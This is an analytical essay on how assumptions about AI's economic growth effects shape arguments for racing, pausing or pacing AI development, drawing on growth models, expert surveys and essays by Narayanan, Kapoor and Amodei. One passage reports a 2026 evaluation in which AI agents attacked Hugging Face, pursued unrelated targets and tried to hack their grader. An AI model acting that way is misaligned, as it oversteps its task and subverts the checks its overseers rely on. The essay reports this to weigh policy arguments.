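# How assumptions about AI's economic impact shape arguments for racing or pausing

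## The two pictures of AI and growth, and the evidence so far

Racing, pausing and pacing are three approaches to developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival company or country. Pausing means stopping work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable, for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Pacing means slowing the improvement of those systems without stopping it.

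Disputes over these approaches are usually about danger and rivalry, but most also depend on a guess about economic growth. If AI will make people many times richer within a decade, a year's delay is very costly, and a rival's head start could be very valuable. If AI will make people only one percent richer, the economic case for hurrying mostly disappears. Published estimates cover this whole range, from AI adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth to the world economy growing by 30 percent a year or more.

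In the low-growth picture, AI adds at most a few percentage points to yearly economic growth over the coming decades. Most academic economists hold some version of this view. In the explosive-growth picture, growth rises to about ten times today's rate in rich countries, and the usual figure is 30 percent a year or more. People who work in or near AI companies are much more likely than economists to expect growth like this.

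### Measuring growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP growth is its yearly percentage increase after correcting for inflation. GDP can grow because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because firms get more out of the same people and machines. The last of these is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists separate the parts with a simple sum:

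growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of an economy's income and owners of capital receive 40 percent. If TFP grows by 1 percent, the capital stock by 2 percent and the workforce by 0.5 percent, output grows by 1 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 2.1 percent. Rich countries grow in roughly this way in an ordinary year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American GDP per person has risen very steadily for 150 years, by about 2 percent a year.

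We can test an argument against both pictures using four yearly growth rates: 2 percent without AI, 3.5 percent for low growth, 10 percent for a middle case and 30 percent for explosive growth. Because growth compounds, differences that look small over one year become very large over ten.

| Yearly growth | Case | Income of 100 after ten years | Time for income to double | Years at 2 percent needed for the same ten-year gain |
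|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | No AI | 122 | 35 years | 10 |
| 3.5 percent | Low growth | 141 | 20 years | 17 |
| 10 percent | Middle | 259 | 7.3 years | 48 |
| 30 percent | Explosive | 1,379 | 2.6 years | 132 |

A decade of 30 percent annual growth would bring more economic change than the United States has seen since the 1890s. For this reason, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and then converting the answer into a growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years, which sounds like a bold forecast, requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while being ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent.

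### The low-growth estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Acemoglu starts from the standard result that a small cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the percentage saved times that activity's share of GDP. If baking is 1 percent of the economy and bakers cut their costs by 10 percent, the economy's productivity rises by 0.1 percent.

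To apply this to AI, one needs to know how much of the economy AI touches and how much it saves there. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that sets out the inputs of several economists side by side, gives Acemoglu's as follows:

1. Tasks that AI could do or help with make up 20 percent of GDP.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of GDP.
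3. On those tasks AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value produced there, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent.
4. The gain in TFP is 4.6 percent of 14.4 percent, or 0.66 percent over ten years.

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year over the decade. An income that would have grown from 100 to 121.9 without AI would reach about 122.7 with AI, and a little more once firms add equipment to match. Acemoglu treated even this as an upper limit, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, the ten-year figure fell to 0.53 percent.

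Three of the four inputs are dated. The 20 percent came from 2023 ratings of what language models of GPT-4's generation could do. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, a different technology with different costs. The 27 percent was the average result of two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, in which people did the job with some help from a chat assistant. The evidence did not include systems that carry out long pieces of work by themselves. The fourth input, labour's share of value, is about as reliable now as it was then.

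Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel showed how much this matters in 2024 by putting other numbers into the same formula. They took exposed tasks to be 60 percent of GDP, the profitable share to be 50 percent, the saving 40 percent and the labour share 57 percent. Their result was 6.8 percent over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's figure, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Newer data do not necessarily raise the estimate much, however. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reran Acemoglu's framework with later studies of AI use and projected a gain in productivity and GDP of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

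Better inputs could change the estimate a lot, but they could not move it out of the low-growth picture, because the formula counts only a single round of savings on the tasks people do today. Suppose AI did every task in the economy at no cost. The first three inputs would then all be 100 percent, and with Acemoglu's labour share the formula would give a gain of 53.5 percent, equal to about 4.4 percent a year for ten years and nothing after that. The formula holds only for small changes, so this figure is the most it can produce, not a forecast.

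The question of whether AI brings a single round of savings therefore comes before any argument over the inputs. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with older inventions on this point. The light bulb raised productivity growth while households and factories were adopting it. Growth then returned to its earlier rate, though output stayed permanently higher. Acemoglu treats AI this way in his calculation. The electric dynamo, by contrast, led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive.

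### How growth could become explosive

The explosive-growth models treat AI as a new kind of worker. Firms can invest output to get more machines but not more people, so adding machines brings diminishing returns. For example, a tenth lathe is of little use to a workshop with two machinists. If AI could do whatever a worker does, firms could buy more labour the way they buy lathes, and this limit would disappear.

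In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how fast such an economy would grow without new inventions. The two researchers, then at the institute Epoch AI, write output as Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where A is the level of technology, which they hold fixed, L is the number of workers, human and digital, and K is capital. Savings pay for both new digital workers and new capital. In this model, growth settles above 30 percent a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of income saved.

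They estimate the cost of a digital worker from the cost of computing. A common guess is that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At the hardware prices of the time, that much computing cost roughly $15,000 a year. The condition then holds if the economy saves about 20 percent of its income, which many rich countries have done and several Asian countries have far exceeded. The estimate assumes that the software is as efficient as the brain and that AI workers are as productive as the average American. It also covers only computing and electricity, so it fits desk work such as accounting better than physical work such as plumbing.

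Invention makes the growth faster still. When AI does research, more output pays for more researchers, who find more ideas, which raise output again. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is technology, K now includes AI labour, and β measures how output responds when firms scale up everything except technology. They use an estimate from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises technology by about 0.32 percent. If β is 1, so that two identical factories make twice as much as one, doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The economy can then reinvest a larger surplus, so the next doubling comes sooner. Growth keeps speeding up as long as β + 0.32 is greater than 1, or β is above 0.68.

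This also fits one reading of history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation then named Open Philanthropy, points out that annual growth of the world economy rose from about 0.03 percent in 5000 BCE to 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Davidson attributes this to a loop in which more ideas produced more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth in the leading economies levelled off at about 2 percent per person. AI systems that substitute well for human labour would restore the loop, because output would pay for more AI systems instead of feeding more people.

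Figures for the economy of 5000 BCE are little better than guesses, and Davidson puts more weight on the recent, steadier data when forecasting the near future. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. The mathematics is fairly robust, and the doubt is about whether AI will be able to replace people in nearly all tasks, including physical ones, as most of the results require.

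### The bottleneck argument

Farming suggests what could happen if AI can replace people in most tasks but not the rest. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones on a farmer in Illinois who, in 2018, harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Corn became very cheap, and farming fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Automation on that scale hardly shows in today's growth figures, because once food is cheap people spend their money on other things, and those things now limit the economy.

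Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5, which means that tasks mostly depend on each other. At that value, if AI made half the economy's tasks free and unlimited and workers in the other half carried on as before, output would double and then stop rising. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would quadruple and then stop rising.

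A doubling is far more than anything in Acemoglu's estimate, so the bottleneck argument is compatible with very large gains. Their effect on annual growth depends on how long they take. Over ten years, a doubling adds about 7 percent a year and a quadrupling about 15 percent. Over thirty years, they add 2.3 and 4.7 percent. With nine tenths of tasks automated, the same calculation gives a rise of ten to a hundred times, so most of the possible gain comes late, from the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest.

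Charles Jones has done the most to estimate when this might happen. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measure how much automation contributed to past American growth. They find that the productivity of machines has risen at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour and general know-how combined, and that automation contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They then run their model forward twice, once with automation continuing at the pace of American business as a whole and once at the much faster pace of the computer sector. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay critical of the paper, cites its headline figures as output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti label the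 draft very preliminary and warn that its numbers will change.

In the article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that supplied the 2 percent figure above, Jones is less confined to the low-growth picture than those dates suggest. Jones finds both a great acceleration and business as usual possible within a generation, and thinks that growth could pass 5 percent a year once AI has automated nearly all the weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. (After the article had reached the proof stage, the AI company Anthropic approached Jones, who has been on leave there as a paid employee since 30 June 2026.)

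Moll and Imas make the case against a fast explosion without doubting the technology. They think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they show that an ordinary textbook growth model produces explosive growth if one feeds it the right values. Yet they regard growth above 10 percent as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That is 2 or 3 points above the historical rate, near the top of the low-growth picture. By their account, double-digit growth needs five things at once:

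- Firms automate quickly and across the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on what AI produces, so that messy jobs, goods that people value for the human contact, and scarce physical inputs such as land do not absorb the money.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology itself takes off.

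The list is useful, though not every condition on it is necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's digital-worker calculation reaches 30 percent growth without any technological progress, so growth could be explosive, at least on paper, even if the fifth condition failed. The first two conditions matter most. Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would still win the bet if growth reached 10 percent, the middle test rate, even though that would refute their argument.

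Researchers at Epoch AI reply that bottlenecks limit growth less than economists suppose. Their simulation of AI and the economy, GATE, includes bottlenecks between tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated just 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and that 30 percent growth requires automating about 50 to 70 percent. Under the model's default settings, then, very fast growth does not require full automation.

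### Anthropic's scenarios

A more conventional model produces a result rather similar to Epoch AI's, so the optimism of Epoch AI's model may not explain its result. Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, presented the more conventional model in a September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company with an obvious interest in the subject. The paper extends the kind of task model that Acemoglu used and runs it to 2030 under three sets of assumptions.

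| Scenario | Tasks AI affects | Share of those tasks done with AI | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20 percent | 20 percent | 1.6 percent higher |
| Substantial | 30 percent | 40 percent | 8.3 percent higher |
| Extreme | 50 percent | 60 percent | 32 percent higher |

The modest case is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five workers in office, professional and managerial jobs is unemployed. Multiplying half of all tasks by 60 percent gives 30 percent of tasks done with AI, the same share at which growth in GATE passes 20 percent. AI in the Anthropic paper sometimes assists a worker where GATE's AI replaces one, but the two models give roughly similar results once AI is doing a third of the work. Neither establishes how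 soon that will happen. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say that these are not predictions.

Some of the omissions in their model lower its growth estimate. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. AI's effect on research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity even in the extreme case, because physical tasks such as running experiments limit how much research gains from AI. The model also leaves out the loop that Davidson's argument depends on, in which research leads to further automation, so they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Other omissions could make the growth estimate too high, since the model has no financial crises, political resistance or catastrophes.

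### What economists, AI experts and executives expect

Models can be made to produce nearly any result, so it helps to know which results informed people believe. The most careful attempt to find out is a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average to complete, and the experts were paid $100 an hour.

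The design separates the question of how capable AI will become from the question of how capable AI will affect the economy, which most forecasts combine. Respondents first assigned probabilities to three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and works as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The descriptions covered what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. Respondents then forecast growth based on what they expected to happen, and again assuming each scenario.

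Economists gave the slow scenario 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their growth forecasts barely moved.

| Group (median forecast of yearly US growth) | 2025–2029, as expected | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, as expected | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
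| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

American growth averaged 2.4 percent from 2021 to 2025. The economists expect growth in total factor productivity to rise only from the recent 1 percent a year to 1.2 percent by 2030 and 1.5 percent by 2050, or 2.5 percent by 2050 with rapid AI. These rates are modest for a world with machines better than people at most things, but well outside recent experience. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. In the rapid scenario, the economy of 2050 would be a quarter larger than otherwise.

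For arguments about racing and pausing, the most important finding is that experts' long-run economic forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about AI's effects, rather than about how far AI will progress. Experts who expect the same AI capabilities in 2030 can still expect quite different economies in 2050. Karger and colleagues found this by measuring how much of the spread in forecasts came from each source of disagreement. They were testing a claim by Tom Cunningham, an economist who gathered dozens of predictions in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). He had argued that people differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and that they would largely agree on the economics if they agreed on that.

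News of an AI breakthrough would therefore change economists' growth forecasts only modestly. Capabilities have advanced quickly since the survey closed in February 2026, so respondents would have good reason to put more weight on the rapid scenario now. But an economist who became certain of that scenario would, at the median, raise the growth forecast for 2050 from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, the low-growth test rate. This economist and an engineer at an AI company differ in their beliefs about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow and uneven diffusion, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

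The forecasters were less certain than the medians alone suggest. With rapid AI, the typical economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent. For AI experts, the equivalent figures were 2.3 and 9.3 percent, and some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and only 147, about 3 percent, finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers for experience and region, but no weighting can correct for whatever makes a person willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

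*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, suggests that the two groups disagree more because of their starting beliefs than because of their beliefs about AI. That fits the two histories that Davidson describes. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady 2 percent growth will want strong evidence before expecting a break from it, while someone who starts from 10,000 years of accelerating growth will see the steady period as the exception.

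Company executives are closer to the use of AI than either camp. *Firm Data on AI*, published in early 2026 by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, a little under half a point a year. That annual rate is several times Acemoglu's, though it refers to output per worker and not to TFP, and it is far from explosive. Executives are also in a poor position to foresee changes that come from outside their firms, such as new competitors built around AI from the start.

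### Growth so far

In the latest figures, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The economy grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months, and the annual rate is what that growth would amount to if it continued for a year. Faster investment was a main reason for the acceleration. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the upward revision of the third-quarter figure partly to AI data centre construction and software spending.

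Growth in a single quarter is very weak evidence of the trend. Brown's chart shows growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the next and 0.2 percent at the end of that year. In *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, Chinn (2026) cites forecasts that growth will slow to 2.9 percent in the last quarter of 2026. A new data centre also adds to GDP during construction, whether or not its computers ever make anyone more productive. Output per hour is a better sign of AI's benefit, and it rose by a healthy but unremarkable 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

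GDP may be a poor measure of AI's economic effect at this stage. The newsletter *Import AI* describes a paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, who estimate that the American AI sector produced about 250 billion dollars of output in 2025. After adjusting for improvements in quality, they estimate that this output is growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year. Yet the sector is less than 1 percent of the economy, and falling prices hide much of its growth from the official figures. An optimist can read this as the early part of a very steep growth curve. Anyone persuaded by the corn harvest example will expect the sector's prices to keep falling and its share of GDP to stay small.

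The growth data do not yet show which picture is right. Korinek and colleagues make the same point about the labour market, where the muted effects so far fit both a modest scenario and the first stage of an extreme one. In their model, the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios are close together at first, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

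## Finding the growth assumption inside an argument

People who argue for racing or pausing seldom state the growth rate they have in mind. A reader can usually recover it in four steps:

1. Write the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. Add any premise that the author leaves unsaid but the conclusion cannot do without.
2. Mark each premise that needs a growth rate and write the rate beside it. If the author gives no figure, try the four test rates (2, 3.5, 10 and 30 percent) and note where the premise stops being true.
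3. Separate the claims about what AI can do, how much output will rise, and how dangerous AI is.
4. Check that the benefits and the risks come from the same picture of growth.

The third step is necessary because authors often shift from one kind of claim to another. A forecast of what AI can do is not enough to establish how much output will rise. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only modestly faster growth even from AI that surpasses people at most tasks. AI's effect on output also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A program that finds security holes is dangerous as soon as a criminal gets it, while a hospital may need years to put the same program to good use.

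The fourth step catches two common errors. Some people count the benefits of explosive growth but assume that AI will be about as dangerous as earlier inventions. Others count the dangers of AI that can outdo people at nearly everything but value its benefits like those of another useful product. The benefits could be large and the risks small, or the reverse, but an author who thinks so should give a reason. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030 passes this check because the same assumptions produce both the growth and the unemployment in the title of Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026).

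### Slow diffusion and "AI as Normal Technology"

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity and the internet, and they want governments to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. Their argument runs roughly like this:

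1. AI changes the economy only when people build applications and reorganise their work around them.
2. This takes decades.
3. Both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its use, not from its development.
4. Institutions therefore have time to adapt, and can put their defences where people use AI.
5. Limits on who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers.
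6. Conclusion: governments should build resilience instead of restricting access.

The claims that change takes decades and that institutions have time both depend on an assumed growth rate. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure, but diffusion over decades fits a low-growth scenario, so 3.5 percent is a reasonable figure to use. As evidence of slow diffusion, they cite electric power, which barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also cite a study finding that, in August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI figures are now old, but most of the executives surveyed in early 2026 had still seen no effect on productivity.

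If the economy grows at 10 or 30 percent a year, AI cannot be taking decades to diffuse, so the reassurance that there is time no longer holds. The objection to restrictions does not depend on growth in the same way, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and licensing requirements do not stop people who ignore them. Part of the case for resilience therefore holds even if growth is explosive.

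Narayanan and Kapoor partly run this test themselves, sorting their proposals by whether each would still help if they are wrong about AI. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and research on risks would help either way. Promoting open models and spreading authority among many regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these last two cautiously while preparing to change course.

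Writing down a growth rate does not commit anyone to believing it. They might object to putting numbers on the argument, because they reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, there being neither similar past events nor precise models to base that probability on. But trying several growth rates is one way to apply their own principle of preferring policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

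The weakest premise is about danger, not growth. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try an AI system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so a badly behaved system would fail early. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they extend the point to AI that improves itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. This reasoning is reasonable for accidents in ordinary use but has little bearing on deliberate attacks.

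In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is changing the job market slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. Thompson can hold both views without making the error of pairing explosive risks with ordinary benefits, because danger can grow faster than output. An attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this difference, explaining that they base their view of jobs on diffusion and their view of misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

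Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic on that question, for reasons that don't depend on whether growth is 2 percent or 30 percent. Automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained from these tools because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes are not painless, and recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time.

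The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, and therefore "normal". It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The disagreement is partly about the word "normal", since Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to electricity too. The criticism still applies to anyone who treats slow growth as proof that AI is safe.

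The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell notes that it does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, so their essay does not address the military case for racing.

### The electricity comparison

Some supporters of a pause describe themselves as friends of technology and growth who make a single exception for AI. One reply is that pausing AI today would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology among many, but much of what came later depended on it. Written out, the argument is:

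1. AI that can substitute for human workers will raise economic growth about tenfold.
2. AI will then account for nearly all growth.
3. Halting the source of nearly all growth amounts to halting technology itself.
4. AI's dangers do not differ in kind from those of earlier technologies.
5. Conclusion: a pause on AI would be as great a mistake as a pause on electricity in 1880.

The first premise comes straight from the explosive-growth models. A reader can check the second at each test rate by assuming that everything other than AI still contributes 2 percent growth a year.

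| Yearly growth with AI | Part due to AI | AI's share of all growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07 percent (Acemoglu's estimate) | 0.07 points | 3 percent |
| 3.5 percent | 1.5 points | 43 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 points | 80 percent |
| 30 percent | 28 points | 93 percent |

"Nearly all" is accurate if growth is 30 percent and slightly exaggerated if it is 10 percent. It is wrong at 3.5 percent, where AI would account for 43 percent of growth, though that would still be a remarkable share for one technology. At the 4 to 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, AI would account for 50 to 60 percent. A pause would then be expensive, but most of the growth people are used to would continue.

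Even at 30 percent, the comparison depends on what a pause stops. Almost nobody had electric power in 1880, so halting electricity would have meant doing without it, whereas a pause on making AI more capable would leave existing systems in use. The closer comparison is a freeze on dynamo design while factories kept installing dynamos. Factories took decades to learn to use the dynamos they had, so a freeze of a few years might have set them back rather little. Firms could likewise spend a pause putting today's AI to work, including in robots, and growth might well rise in the meantime. An opponent of pausing can answer that if governments enforced a pause by limiting the supply of chips, they would also slow robotics, because training robots in simulation takes a lot of computing power.

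Taken by itself, the comparison with electricity also combines explosive benefits with ordinary risks. Growth becomes explosive in the models because AI can do whatever a worker does, which includes the work of hackers, soldiers and virologists. Electricity can start a fire, but it cannot plan an attack or hide one. The danger from AI may still turn out to be small, but electricity's safety record is not evidence for that.

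A defender of the comparison can avoid the error by accepting that AI is dangerous. On this view, earlier technologies also destroyed whole ways of life. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to welcome them and whose cultures often died out, but humanity as a whole went on. AI might replace humanity in the same way, and friendship, discovery and joy could continue among digital minds. This version is consistent because it draws both its benefits and its risks from the same assumption of explosive growth. But it depends on the moral claim that progress could justify replacing humanity, which no growth rate can support or refute.

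The comparison does expose a weakness in the position it is used against. Suppose a supporter of a pause fears AI because it could outthink and overpower everyone, but also says that going without it for a while would be no greater a loss than going without any other product. This supporter is assuming that AI's risks would be explosive and its benefits ordinary. A system able to overpower humanity could presumably also do most jobs and most research, so going without it would mean giving up a great deal. The supporter can admit this loss and argue that the danger is greater, or show that the danger would arrive before most of the benefits.

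### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects much faster growth than most economists do and still wants AI to progress more slowly. Moll and Imas cite Amodei's public forecast that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei gave a range of 10 to 20 percent. His argument for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from September, can be written as follows:

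1. AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth.
2. AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors.
3. AI that was more capable than today's worst-behaved systems, and behaved no better, could do catastrophic damage.
4. With an extra year or two, researchers could greatly reduce this risk.
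5. The reduction in risk is worth more than what the world would lose by waiting.
6. Conclusion: developers should slow down, but not stop.

The fifth premise is added because the conclusion needs it. Only the first and fifth premises depend on a growth rate, which Amodei puts at 10 to 15 percent. The premises about danger concern what AI can do, so whether they are true doesn't depend on economic growth.

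Amodei bases the third premise on an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them, but the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

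A high growth forecast makes Amodei's conclusion harder to defend, because waiting would mean giving up more growth. Someone who agreed about the danger but expected growth of only 3.5 percent would have a stronger economic case for pacing. The electricity comparison, by contrast, becomes weaker as the growth rate falls.

Amodei's predictions of both benefits and dangers assume very rapid progress, and his interview with Patel gives a reason to expect the dangers first. He described two fast curves, one for what AI can do and a later one for its spread through the economy. His hunch was that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, and he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five at most. New medicines must pass trials and reach patients, while a botnet can do harm without waiting for approval. Even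 with a vaccine, distribution can be slow, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio many decades after one became available. If Amodei is right about the timing, slowing the growth of AI's capabilities would give defenders time while the economy adopted the AI that already existed.

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) recommends pacing even to people who want faster growth, with the slogan "smooth AI is fast AI". That could be right if a serious accident would turn the public or governments against AI for years, but if no such accident is coming, pacing only slows progress.

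The Hugging Face incident also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that the risks of AI come mainly from its use. The agents did their damage during a test, which shows that AI can cause harm before firms adopt it. This holds even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, the damage was small and stronger security at the target is the kind of defence they recommend.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries fixed odds of disaster. He argues that developers and governments can make the risks very small through their choices, and asks for laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of progress. He opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The argument from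 benefits depends on an assumed growth rate, as does any attempt to put an economic value on staying ahead. The safety claim doesn't depend on growth, but it matters most because Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, and no amount of growth would then justify continuing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the risks can be made small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and thinks that the company's own racing pushes its rivals to race. Amodei acknowledges the tension, but answers that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz grants that this sometimes happens. Their dispute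 is about how well current methods can control AI, so a better growth forecast would not reduce their disagreement.

The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a different complaint, that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects especially to the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors work in a similar way, but they have government power behind them. An evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the company employees they worked beside would soon apply for a job there. After Karpf's piece appeared in September, Amodei called for legislation in his November essay. As Mowshowitz notes, Amodei's proposal would leave American states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm. This answers much of the complaint about self-regulation, but not who would pay the evaluators.

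### Forecasts and business interests

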